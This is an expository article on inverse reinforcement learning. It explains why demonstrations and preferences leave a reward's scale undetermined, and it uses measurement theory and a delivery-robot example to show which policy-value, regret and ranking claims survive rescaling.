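# Comparing policies when the scale of the reward is unknown

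## Policies, returns and rewards inferred from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes recorded behaviour, such as a skilled driver's trips, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In a broad sense, the term also covers inference from preferences, where a person looks at two recordings and picks the better one.

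A reward function inferred from a demonstrator's driving can be used to evaluate another way of driving by the demonstrator's standards. Behaviour usually doesn't determine the overall scale of the reward, though, so a score of 50 may mean nothing even when it is still meaningful to say that one policy beats another. We need a few definitions to work out which statements are meaningful.

### States, actions, policies and value

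The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents it as the model that IRL shares with dynamic discrete choice, the part of econometrics that infers people's preferences from their choices over time. At each time step the world is in some *state*, and an agent picks an *action*. The *transition law* gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state, or in some versions to each pair of state and action. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

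A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A rule that always does the same thing in the same state is the special case where one of the probabilities is 1. (Economists tend to use the word for taxes and regulations; here it always means a decision rule.)

Run a policy once, add up the discounted rewards, and the total is the *return* of that run. Returns differ from run to run, since the starting state, the transitions and sometimes the policy itself involve chance. The *value* of the policy is its expected return:

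V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

where π is the policy and s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states at successive steps. If every run has the same finite length, discounting is optional and the value can be the plain expected sum of the rewards. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, write it that way.

The transition law and the reward function determine the value of any policy, though calculating it may take a lot of computation on a large problem. If the reward function is missing, nothing else in the model can replace it.

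### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a building. Every episode lasts the same number of steps, there is no discounting, and the robot's owner cares about two things only:

reward = a × deliveries − c × collisions

Let a be the value of one delivery and c the penalty for one collision. The owner can choose from three policies. The counts below are averages per episode, and the last column is calculated with a and c both equal to 1.

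| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | Value if a = c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |

B comes out best, with A just behind. C never hits anything, but it hardly delivers anything either.

The arithmetic is an instance of a general formula, which Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive in three lines. Describe each state by a list of *features*, φ(s). For the robot there are two: the first is 1 on a step with a delivery and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for collisions. The reward at a step is then a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with weights w = (a, −c). Put this into the definition of value:

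V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step and in every run. The remaining expectation, μ(π), is the list of *feature counts*, which are the expected amounts of each feature the policy produces, with later occurrences discounted if γ is below 1. For the robot, γ is 1, so the counts are undiscounted. Policy A has μ = (10, 4), so its value is (1, −1) · (10, 4) = 6.

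The formula splits a value into counts and weights. The counts depend on the policy and its surroundings, so anyone can estimate them by running the robot, or a simulation of it, and keeping a tally, without knowing what the owner wants. The owner's preferences set the weights, which can't be learned by watching policy A, however long one watches.

Two policies with the same feature counts have the same value whatever the weights are, and Abbeel and Ng built a learning method on this fact. Their algorithm searches for a policy whose feature counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the new policy's value then lies within ε of the expert's value too. This guarantee holds even though, as Abbeel and Ng concede, the algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward function. The condition on the weights is needed because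 multiplying them all by ten could make the same gap in counts produce a gap in value ten times as large. But the method only helps with policies whose counts are close to the expert's. A, B and C differ from one another on both features, so to compare them someone has to decide how much weight to give a collision.

A weighted sum can represent complicated preferences, because the features themselves can be as complicated as one likes. For Atari video games, Brown and colleagues use a neural network to compute 64 features from the screen and then weight those features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also presents the linear case as a search for weights whose best policy reproduces the expert's feature counts. However, the features have to include whatever the demonstrator cares about. If the robot's owner also minds noise, no choice of a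 and c will express that.

### When nobody can write the reward down

For some tasks the reward is obvious. In chess, as Rawat and Rust point out, it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that play against themselves with this reward have become far stronger than any human. Tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no such rule for setting the reward.

Abbeel and Ng use driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and further away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and doesn't change lanes too often. A reward function for driving has to state exactly how to trade these off against each other. Abbeel and Ng say that they drive competently but could not write such a function down with confidence. They add that calling the driver's true reward "personal happiness" doesn't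 help, because a learning algorithm needs that happiness as a function of the states of the road. In practice, engineers adjust the reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right, and Abbeel and Ng consider this a serious barrier to using reinforcement learning at all.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is motivated by the fact that demonstrating a behaviour is easier than specifying a reward for it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality, since real demonstrators make mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, emphasises that the data include the state, the action and the next state, but not the reward. In Kang's examples, which come from well outside robotics, a labour economist sees which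 job offers workers accept, a marketing analyst sees which coupons customers redeem, and a health economist sees which treatments physicians choose. Each wants to infer the trade-off behind the choice.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. To learn how travellers weigh traffic and distance against things like hills, safety and scenery, Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The routes recommended using this function were 16 to 24 per cent better on the project's measure of route quality.

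One could skip the reward and copy the behaviour directly, by training a program to predict what the expert does in each state. This works well for some purposes, but blindly retracing the expert's path fails on a highway because the traffic is different each time. A more basic problem here is that a copy of the expert cannot be used to judge whether policy A is better than policy B when neither is what the expert did. That comparison requires some account of what the expert was trying to achieve.

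The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inferring a reward function from behaviour as inherently ill-posed, since several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. In the extreme case, a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, including the expert's, so it fits any demonstration of optimal behaviour.

### Evaluating a policy under an unseen reward

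Brown and Niekum (2017) turned this into an evaluation problem in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating example is a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed by watching people do it. Before using the robot, people would like some assurance that it does the job nearly as well as the best possible policy would, judged by the demonstrators' standards. If the assurance is too weak, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

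In general, the evaluator has a decision process with no reward function, a set of demonstrations, and an *evaluation policy*, which is the policy being assessed. The task is to bound, with high confidence, how much is lost by using the evaluation policy instead of the policy that is best under the demonstrator's unknown reward. The evaluation policy can come from any source, such as learning from the same demonstrations, tuning by hand, or training on another task with a known reward. Brown and Niekum tested three such policies in a driving simulator. One avoided other cars and favoured the right-hand lane, one stayed on the road but ignored the traffic, and one stayed on the road and tried to hit other cars. The only demonstration was a collision-free drive of 100 steps.

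Evaluating a policy from demonstrations is harder than the usual evaluation problem in reinforcement learning. That problem often involves judging a new policy from records of an old one, which is called off-policy evaluation. Those records contain the rewards, and the evaluator typically knows the policy that produced them. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, stress that with demonstrations both the rewards and the policy are unknown.

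Three further terms come up constantly in this work.

The first is the *posterior over rewards*, a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to infer this distribution, rather than a single best guess, from prior knowledge and an expert's actions. A reward function gains probability if the expert's actions would have been good choices under it. Preferences can be used in place of actions. In the method of Brown and colleagues, a reward function gains probability if it gives a higher total reward to the recording that the person preferred.

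*Regret* is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy being evaluated, both under the same reward function. Brown and Niekum call it expected value difference. If B is the delivery robot's best possible policy and a = c = 1, then A has a regret of 1 and C has a regret of 4.

Because the reward is uncertain, a policy's value and regret are uncertain too, and the posterior over reward functions gives a distribution for each. *Value at risk*, a term from finance, is a chosen quantile of such a distribution. For regret, the quantile is high. A 0.95 value at risk of 2 means that, given the evidence so far, there is a 95 per cent probability that the regret is at most 2. For a policy's value, the quantile is low, often the 5th percentile, so the policy probably does at least that well. Both measures are cautious, but less drastic than assuming the worst reward function imaginable.

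An upper bound of 2 on a policy's regret doesn't show how good the policy is unless the scale of the reward is known. In the 2019 paper, which tested such bounds on Atari games, Brown and Niekum note that they do not know the scale of the true reward, so their results are most useful for comparing several policies with one another.

The delivery robot is a small example of the same difficulty. Suppose its owner never said that a = c = 1, and someone inferred a and c by watching the owner steer the robot for a week, or by asking which of two recorded episodes the owner liked better. The counts in the table don't change, because they don't depend on the owner. But everything computed from the weights is now in doubt: that B is worth 7, that it leads A by 1, that its lead over C is four times its lead over A, and that it is the best of the three. Which of these numbers and comparisons can the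 owner trust?

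## Why behaviour does not reveal the scale of a reward

Suppose the delivery robot's owner values a delivery at 1 and a collision at -1. Multiplying both numbers by 100 raises the value of policy B from 7 to 700 and its lead over policy A from 1 to 100, but an owner who always makes the best choice would steer the robot exactly as before. An observer would therefore see the same behaviour under both rewards, however long they watched.

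If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, the argument also needs an assumption about how often. People tend to omit that assumption when they say IRL recovers a reward "up to scale".

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to work out what a kind of data can determine. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would learn from unlimited data, such as the best policy or the probability of each choice. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can separate R₁ from R₂. The function f therefore divides reward functions into groups, a division they call its *invariance partition*, and a learning algorithm can at best find the right group. That is enough for some purposes. For example, if every reward in the group has the same best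 policy, the data are enough to find that policy.

For the scale, what matters is whether R and kR always fall into the same group, where k is any positive number.

### A demonstrator who always picks the best action

The *action value* Q(s, x) is the expected total reward from taking action x in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. (Most papers write the action as a, but here a is already the value of a delivery.) The Bellman equation splits this total into the reward now and the value of the best continuation:

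Q(s, x) = R(s, x) + γ E[ max_y Q(s′, y) ]

Here s′ is the next state and y ranges over the actions available there. If we replace R with kR and Q with kQ, both sides of the equation are multiplied by k. This holds on the right-hand side because k factors out of the expectation and, being positive, out of the maximum. The new action values are therefore k times the old ones. The same actions still have the highest value in each state, so an optimal demonstrator behaves identically under R and kR.

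Optimal behaviour leaves much more than the reward's scale undetermined. Optimal actions show only that they maximise the action value, a point that *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces to Kalman's 1964 work on control theory. For example, a reward that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the demonstrator did in that state, and 0 otherwise, fits any consistent demonstrator perfectly but contains nothing about deliveries or collisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that in all but the most trivial environments, two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently.

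When the features are known, choices can narrow down the ratio of c to a. Suppose the robot's owner, offered policies A, B and C, always takes B. B beats A if 8a − c is more than 10a − 4c, which means c is more than two-thirds of a. B beats C if 8a − c is more than 3a, which means c is less than 5a. A collision is therefore between two-thirds and five times as bad as a delivery is good. Both conditions hold for a = 1 and c = 2, and also for a = 100 and c = 200.

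### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

The usual model of a demonstrator's mistakes is the *softmax* rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(x | s) = exp(β Q(s, x)) / Σ_y exp(β Q(s, y))

The number β is the *inverse temperature*. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the demonstrator becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. The reciprocal, τ = 1/β, is the *temperature* or noise level. Some papers use β for other quantities. Rawat and Rust use it for the discount factor, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the temperature.

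With only two actions, the rule simplifies to

log( P(better) / P(worse) ) = β × gap

where the gap is the difference between the two action values. An observer can estimate the left-hand side by counting. If the demonstrator picks the better action 73 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is 1, so β × gap = 1. A gap of 1 with β = 1 fits. A gap of 100 with β = 0.01 fits just as well, as does any other pair whose product is 1. Another million observations would give the product to more decimal places without separating its two factors.

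*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) makes the same point about two-player competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks exactly like a highly irrational player with a lot at stake.

Many IRL methods use a variant called maximum causal entropy, in which the agent values its rewards plus τ times the entropy, or unpredictability, of its own choices. The temperature now enters the value of the future as well as the choice today:

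Q(s, x) = R(s, x) + γ E[ τ log Σ_y exp(Q(s′, y)/τ) ]

This second appearance of τ does not let us separate it from the reward. If we multiply R, τ and Q by k, the ratio Q/τ inside the exponential stays the same and k factors out of every term, so the equation still holds. The choice probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on Q/τ.

Observing whole sequences of choices doesn't reveal the scale either. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, gives a formula for the probability that a traveller takes a particular route through a road network. The formula subtracts a term for the starting point from the route's total reward, divides the result by the noise scale, and takes the exponential. Every reward is therefore still divided by the same noise scale.

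The product β × gap can itself be hard to measure. A demonstrator who picks the better action 99.9 per cent of the time has a product of about 6.9, and at 99.99 per cent the product is about 9.2. In either case, a hundred observations would probably contain no mistakes. The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes a term for this difficulty, which can become large when behaviour is nearly deterministic. If the demonstrator never errs, the frequencies put no upper limit on the product.

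### Choosing between two recordings

For preferences the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the same rule to the returns of two recordings, G₁ and G₂:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G₁ − G₂)))

Again, we can determine only the product of β and the reward. Suppose the robot's owner compares two recordings with the same number of collisions, one with nine deliveries and the other with eight. The returns differ by a. If the owner prefers the recording with nine deliveries 73 per cent of the time, then βa = 1. In a second pair, the deliveries are equal but one recording has an extra collision. The owner prefers the one with fewer collisions 88 per cent of the time, so βc = 2. Dividing the second result by the first eliminates β and gives c = 2a, so a collision is twice as bad as a delivery is good. This is much more precise than the range from two-thirds to five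 that optimal behaviour gave, but a could still be 1 or 100.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses preferences of this kind to adjust language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard approaches use a fixed β to represent the overall noisiness of the feedback. This assumes that departures from the reward are uniform random noise, when some may be systematic biases. The paper proposes altering β, which weights observations by how faithful they probably are.

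Letting β vary still doesn't give the reward a unit. Suppose two people have the same reward and compare the same pair of recordings. One picks the better recording 73 per cent of the time and the other 88 per cent, so the second person's β is twice the first's. But if we halve both values of β and double the reward, every probability stays the same.

People who sometimes make mistakes provide better data for learning the size of a reward than people who never do. A noiseless comparison depends only on which return is higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that a noiseless ranking of every possible stretch of behaviour is the same under R and kR. In some environments, the ranking also stays the same under any change to the individual rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Noisy comparisons are less ambiguous because mistakes become rarer as the difference in return grows,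 so the frequency of mistakes indicates how large the difference is.

Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, in which every pair comes up many times. For example, if a person picks the wrong recording 10 per cent of the time however much the two differ in reward, an observer can't infer the size of the difference from the frequency of mistakes, and again learns only the order.

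### What changes when β is known

Now suppose the analyst knows that β = 1. A demonstrator who picks the better action 73 per cent of the time must have a reward gap of 1. Doubling the reward would double the gap and raise the percentage to 88, so R and 2R no longer produce the same data.

If a softmax demonstrator's β is known, IRL can therefore recover the scale of the reward, contrary to the slogan that it recovers rewards only up to scale. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given β, the softmax policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states, neither of which includes rescaling. With β given, noisy comparisons between arbitrary stretches of behaviour determine even more, namely the reward of every transition that can happen.

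Skalse and colleagues do not contradict the earlier derivation, because their data source takes a reward R as its input and holds β constant. If β is unknown, the input is the pair (R, β), and (kR, β/k) gives the same output. The analyst can't tell these pairs apart from recorded choices alone. For example, if an agent chooses one of two options 73 per cent of the time, the gap in reward between them is 1/β, so choosing a value for β also sets the unit of reward.

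Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explicitly set the noise level τ to 1 because the scale of the reward and τ are not separately identified, and they interpret rewards and policy values in the resulting units. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adopts the same convention and notes that behaviour alone identifies r/τ, the reward divided by the noise level, but not an unknown τ.

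A value of 50 in these units means 50 times the demonstrator's noise level, so it depends on how careful the demonstrator was as well as on what they wanted. If a second owner had the same preferences as the first but twice the β, the inferred rewards would be twice as large. Comparing the two sets of numbers directly would suggest that the second owner cares more about deliveries, when they only demonstrated the task more carefully.

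A formula that Cao and colleagues prove for the entropy-regularised model shows where τ enters. Every reward that produces a policy π has the form

R(s, x) = τ log π(x | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

where v can be any function of the state. The probabilities π come from the recordings. With choice probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, the logarithms are −0.31 and −1.31. They differ by 1, so the first term differs by τ between the two actions. Cao and colleagues take τ as known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same construction when they turn a set of candidate policies into a set of rewards, by multiplying the logarithm of each probability by the temperature.

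One can also fix the size of the reward and estimate τ from the data. Virk and colleagues do this by assuming that the vector of reward weights has a known length C. Behaviour then determines both the weights and the temperature, provided that the features vary enough to separate their weights and the players are not choosing uniformly at random. If the assumed length is a fifth of the true one, the estimated temperature and all the weights come out at a fifth of their true size.

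One test used simulated games with 20 actions per player and eight features. The true weight vector had length 5, the true temperature was 2, and the assumed length ranged from 0.5 to 50. The estimated direction of the weight vector, meaning the relative importance of the features, stayed accurate throughout. An assumed length of 1 would give an estimated temperature of about 0.4.

With unlimited data from a softmax demonstrator, a wrong β also multiplies every difference in value between policies by a constant, but Skalse and Abate prove that it doesn't change the order of the policies in the environment where the reward was learned. Their theorem covers only errors in β, not other errors in the softmax model.

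With limited data, a wrong β can have other effects. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in small grid worlds that used four values of β to generate demonstrators ranging from random to optimal. The experimenters trained their method on each demonstrator, assuming each of the four values in turn. The learned action probabilities depended on the amount of data as well as the mismatch in β, and slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality appeared to do less harm than overestimating it.

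The error is not a pure change of units, probably because a Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution over rewards, and that prior has its own scale. If the prior favours rewards near 1, the method can't freely multiply the reward by 100 to make up for a β that is 100 times too small. The prior can also make the posterior look informative about the size of the reward. The posterior may be narrow around a = 1 only because the prior made a = 100 improbable.

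### The same convention in economics

Economists who study choices face the same problem but explain the noise differently. In dynamic discrete choice models, the agent makes no mistakes. Each option has an extra payoff, called a shock, that the agent can see and the analyst cannot, and the agent picks the option with the highest total payoff. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities match the softmax rule.

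Kang proves that a model with Gumbel shocks of mean zero and unit scale leads to the same equations as entropy-regularised IRL with τ = 1, and so to the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour. An analyst therefore can't tell from the recordings whether an odd choice was a mistake or a sensible response to something the analyst didn't see. Tran and colleagues caution that the two readings lead to different predictions of behaviour once circumstances change.

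In economists' choice models, multiplying all the payoffs and all the shocks by the same positive number k does not change which option has the highest total, so choices do not reveal the scale. The standard remedy is to fix the variance of the shocks. SAS's software documentation, *The BCHOICE Procedure*, lists "location shift" and "scale shift" as two identification issues in choice models. A location shift adds the same constant to every option, which also leaves choices unchanged.

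In the econometric version, τ = 1 means that the unobserved influences on the agent's choices follow a Gumbel distribution with unit scale. This distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a reward difference of 1 is a little under 0.8 standard deviations of those influences.

### Scale and the other ambiguities

Whereas an unknown scale multiplies the reward, *potential shaping* adds a term to it. For a move from state s to state s′, the term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential. For the robot, this might mean adding 5 to the reward for entering the loading bay and subtracting 5 when it leaves or the episode ends there. In the total, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s), so the value of every action in state s changes by the same amount. Softmax choices depend only on differences between action values, as Rawat and Rust also emphasise,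 so behaviour stays the same.

*Redistribution over next states* arises only if the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose turning left takes the robot into an empty corridor half the time and a crowded one the other half. A reward of 4 for the empty corridor and 0 for the crowded one has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for each. The owner has to choose before knowing which corridor the robot will enter, so the choice is the same under both rewards. Comparisons between recordings can distinguish the two rewards, because a recording shows which corridor the robot entered.

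Cao and colleagues count how many free numbers shaping leaves when rewards depend on the state and the action. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 30 independent probabilities, because the four in each state must add up to 1. The ten numbers that remain free are the values of the potential, one for each state. An unknown temperature adds an eleventh free number, unless the demonstrator chooses actions uniformly at random.

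Further observations can remove the ambiguity from shaping but still leave the scale undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward governs behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under suitably different discount factors, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. But their theorem assumes that τ is known. If it isn't, multiplying the reward and τ by k in both environments leaves both policies unchanged. They note that earlier work, which also used several environments but no entropy regularisation, recovered the reward only up to a shift and a scaling.

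The table below summarises the theorems of Skalse and colleagues and adds the cases where β is unknown, which follow from the scaling argument. The theorems assume a fixed environment, unlimited data and a demonstrator who follows the stated model exactly. "Complete runs" start in one of the environment's starting states, while "stretches" can start and stop anywhere.

| Data source | Does it determine the scale? | What else it leaves open |
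|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing every best action | No | Any change that preserves the set of best actions |
| Softmax policy | Only with β known | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches | Only with β known | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Only with β known | Shaping with an equal potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
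| Noiseless ranking of stretches | No | Rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any distortion that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |
| Noiseless ranking of complete runs | No | At least the same as for noisy comparisons of complete runs |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over complete runs | No | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete runs |
| Numerical returns of complete runs | Yes | Shaping with zero potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |

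A *lottery* is a gamble over runs, such as an even chance of a good run or a bad one. Choices between lotteries show how runs rank and how the differences in value between them compare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result on choice under uncertainty shows that these choices still don't determine the unit or the zero point of the returns.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out some rewards that the other doesn't. But demonstrations, noisy preferences and rankings from the same owner can't together determine the scale if the values of β are unknown, because multiplying the reward by k and dividing every β by k leaves all three unchanged. Of the sources in the table, only the numerical returns contain a unit that doesn't come from an assumption about noise.

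## Checking which performance claims survive a change of scale

If a delivery adds 1 to the reward and a collision subtracts 1, policy B is worth 7, it leads A by 1, its lead over C is four times its lead over A, and it is the best of the three. We can test whether a statement like these depends on the arbitrary scale by replacing every policy's value V with kV + d, where k is any positive number, d is any number, and both are the same for every policy. If some choice of k and d changes whether the statement is true, it has no fixed meaning until somebody supplies a unit, a zero, or both.

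For the robot, the first two statements fail and the last two pass.

### Why values behave like temperatures

The test comes from measurement theory, which studies what people can legitimately infer from numbers assigned to things. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, contrasted two statements about the sun. The statement that its mass is greater than 10⁶ is neither true nor false until someone names a unit, but the statement that its mass is at least ten times the earth's is true in any unit.

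Mass lacks only a natural unit, but everyday temperature scales also lack a natural zero. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) show in *Basic Measurement Theory* that ratios of temperatures therefore depend on the scale. If today's maximum is 110 °F and yesterday's was 100 °F, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If the maximums on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

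Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth stays the same under every admissible change of scale. For a temperature reading V, the admissible changes have the form kV + d. Suppes and Zinnes put cardinal utility, a numerical measure of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, in the same class as temperature. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* turns this idea into a rule that researchers should draw from their measurements only conclusions that hold under every admissible change.

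Policy values belong in this class too. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring how much two reward functions differ, uses a theorem that explains why. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states can turn one into the other. Scaling multiplies every policy's value by k, shaping adds the same d to every value because all policies share the same starting states, and redistribution changes no values. The test therefore covers every change of reward that preserves the complete ranking of policies.

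"Complete" means every policy the robot could follow, including random mixtures, not just the three on the owner's list. If a = 1 and c = 0.8, the values of A, B and C are 6.8, 7.2 and 3. Their order is unchanged, but B's lead over C is now 10.5 times its lead over A. These are different preferences, so some other pair of policies would be ranked differently.

Adding a constant to every reward can raise some policies' values more than others, so it is different from adding a constant to every value. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises all values equally if every episode has the same length, as the robot's do. If policy C's episodes lasted twice as long as B's, this bonus would favour C, and a large enough bonus would put C first.

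### Applying the test to the robot

Tripling the values of policies A, B and C from 6, 7 and 3 to 18, 21 and 9 raises A's regret from 1 to 3. Subtracting 5 from the original values gives 1, 2 and −2, which raises the ratio of B's value to A's from 1.17 to 2. In the table, "normalised regret" means regret divided by the gap between the best and the worst policy, here B and C.

| Kind of claim | Example | Values 6, 7, 3 | Values 18, 21, 9 | Values 1, 2, −2 | Verdict |
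|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value above a threshold | A is worth more than 5 | True | True | False | Needs a unit and a zero |
| Positive value | C is worth more than 0 | True | True | False | Needs a zero |
| Regret below ε | A's regret is below 2 | True | False | True | Needs a unit |
| Percentage improvement | B is less than 20% better than A | True | True | False | Needs a zero |
| Ratio of differences | (B − A)/(B − C) = 1/4 | True | True | True | Survives |
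| Normalised regret | A's normalised regret is 0.25 | True | True | True | Survives |
| Ranking | B beats A, and A beats C | True | True | True | Survives |

The first claim in the table would also fail if we divided the values by 3, since A would then be worth 2.

With three policies, only the ranking and one ratio of value differences survive a change of scale. If the owner sets C's value to 0 and B's to 1, A's must be 0.75. Each additional policy adds one more such ratio.

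Percentage improvements are easy to get wrong because they have no unit but still depend on where zero is set. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a robot can tell that it has seen enough demonstrations. In one of their stopping rules, the robot stops asking for demonstrations once it is confident that its policy beats a baseline policy by a chosen percentage. This percentage is the difference between the two policies' values divided by the baseline's value. If we subtract 6.5 from the delivery robot's values, A is worth −0.5 and B is worth 0.5, and the formula gives B an improvement of −200 per cent over A, even though B is better.

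The rule did well in Trinh and colleagues' simulations, where its F1 score, which penalises both stopping too early and failing to stop, was between 0.95 and 1. But the true and inferred rewards in those simulations were weighted sums of the same features with no constant added, so they shared a zero. An evaluator can't assume a shared zero if the learned reward might contain an arbitrary constant.

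Whether a policy meets a threshold can also depend on the scale of the reward. In their 2019 work on the Atari game Breakout, Brown and Niekum saved a game-playing program at four stages of its training and used inferred rewards to estimate the value of each version. The average estimates were 0.8, 7.4, 12.4 and 21.5, while the actual average scores were 2.2, 16.6, 26.7 and 43.8. With a threshold of 10, two versions would pass on the estimates and three on the actual scores. The order of the four versions is the same on both. The last improvement is 1.4 times the first on the estimates but 1.2 times on the scores, so the two sets of numbers differ by more than a change of units.

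Claims about the accuracy of a learned reward can also fail. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that a reward and a positive multiple of it rank all policies identically, yet the numerical distance between them can be arbitrarily large. Conversely, a very small reward and its negative can be numerically almost the same but rank policies in opposite orders. A learned reward that is "within 0.01 of the true one" may therefore rank policies well or badly.

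Some thresholds don't involve the reward. Suppes and Zinnes describe counting as an absolute scale, with no arbitrary unit or zero. Under a rule allowing at most one collision per episode on average, A fails because it has four, while B and C pass, whatever the owner's reward function is. If people are worried about collisions, limiting the number of collisions is usually better than setting a limit on the value or the regret.

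The test is less strict when part of the scale is known. If the analyst knows the demonstrator's β, k is fixed at 1 and only d is free. "B leads A by 1" then has a definite meaning, in units set by the demonstrator's noise, but "B is worth 7" still doesn't. If instead everyone agrees that an episode where nothing happens is worth 0, d is fixed and k is free, and "B is worth 1.17 times as much as A" survives.

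Passing the test doesn't make a claim informative or correct. "If A is worth more than 2, it is worth more than 1" holds in every unit but gives the owner no information. Suppes and Zinnes accept that their definition may give only a necessary condition for a statement to be meaningful. The ratio of 1/4 also passes, but it was calculated with a = c. If a collision is twice as bad as a delivery is good, the values are 2, 6 and 3, and A comes last.

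### What a regret bound means under a normalisation

Brown and Niekum faced this problem in 2017 when they wanted an upper bound on a policy's regret. They note that multiplying the reward weights by a positive number can put the regret anywhere from zero to infinity. More precisely, a regret of zero stays zero, so the claim that a policy is optimal survives rescaling, but any other regret can become any positive number. They therefore require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which they describe as a common assumption. Any reward function can be rescaled to satisfy this unless it is zero everywhere.

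In a driving simulator, the bounds on regret were 0.85 for the policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for the one that ignored them and 2.44 for the one that tried to hit them. These are cautious bounds at the 0.95 value at risk, averaged over 20 repetitions. It is unclear what unit they are in.

Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, offers a way to answer such questions. Any unambiguous statement that fails the invariance test can be rewritten so that it passes, by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of measurement. "A's regret is below 2" fails. "A's regret is below the value of two deliveries" passes, because the value of a delivery grows and shrinks with everything else. Written out in this way, Brown and Niekum's bound is

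regret ≤ 0.85 × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

If we multiply the weights by 100, both sides of the bound grow by a factor of 100. The bound is therefore meaningful, but only relative to an odd quantity, the sum of the absolute values of the driver's weights. The simulator's reward had six weighted features, one for each of five lanes (counting the strips beside the road) and one for being in a collision.

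Each feature is 0 or 1 at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted count of a feature can't exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. When the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, no policy's regret can exceed 10 either. A bound of 0.85 is therefore low compared with the largest possible regret.

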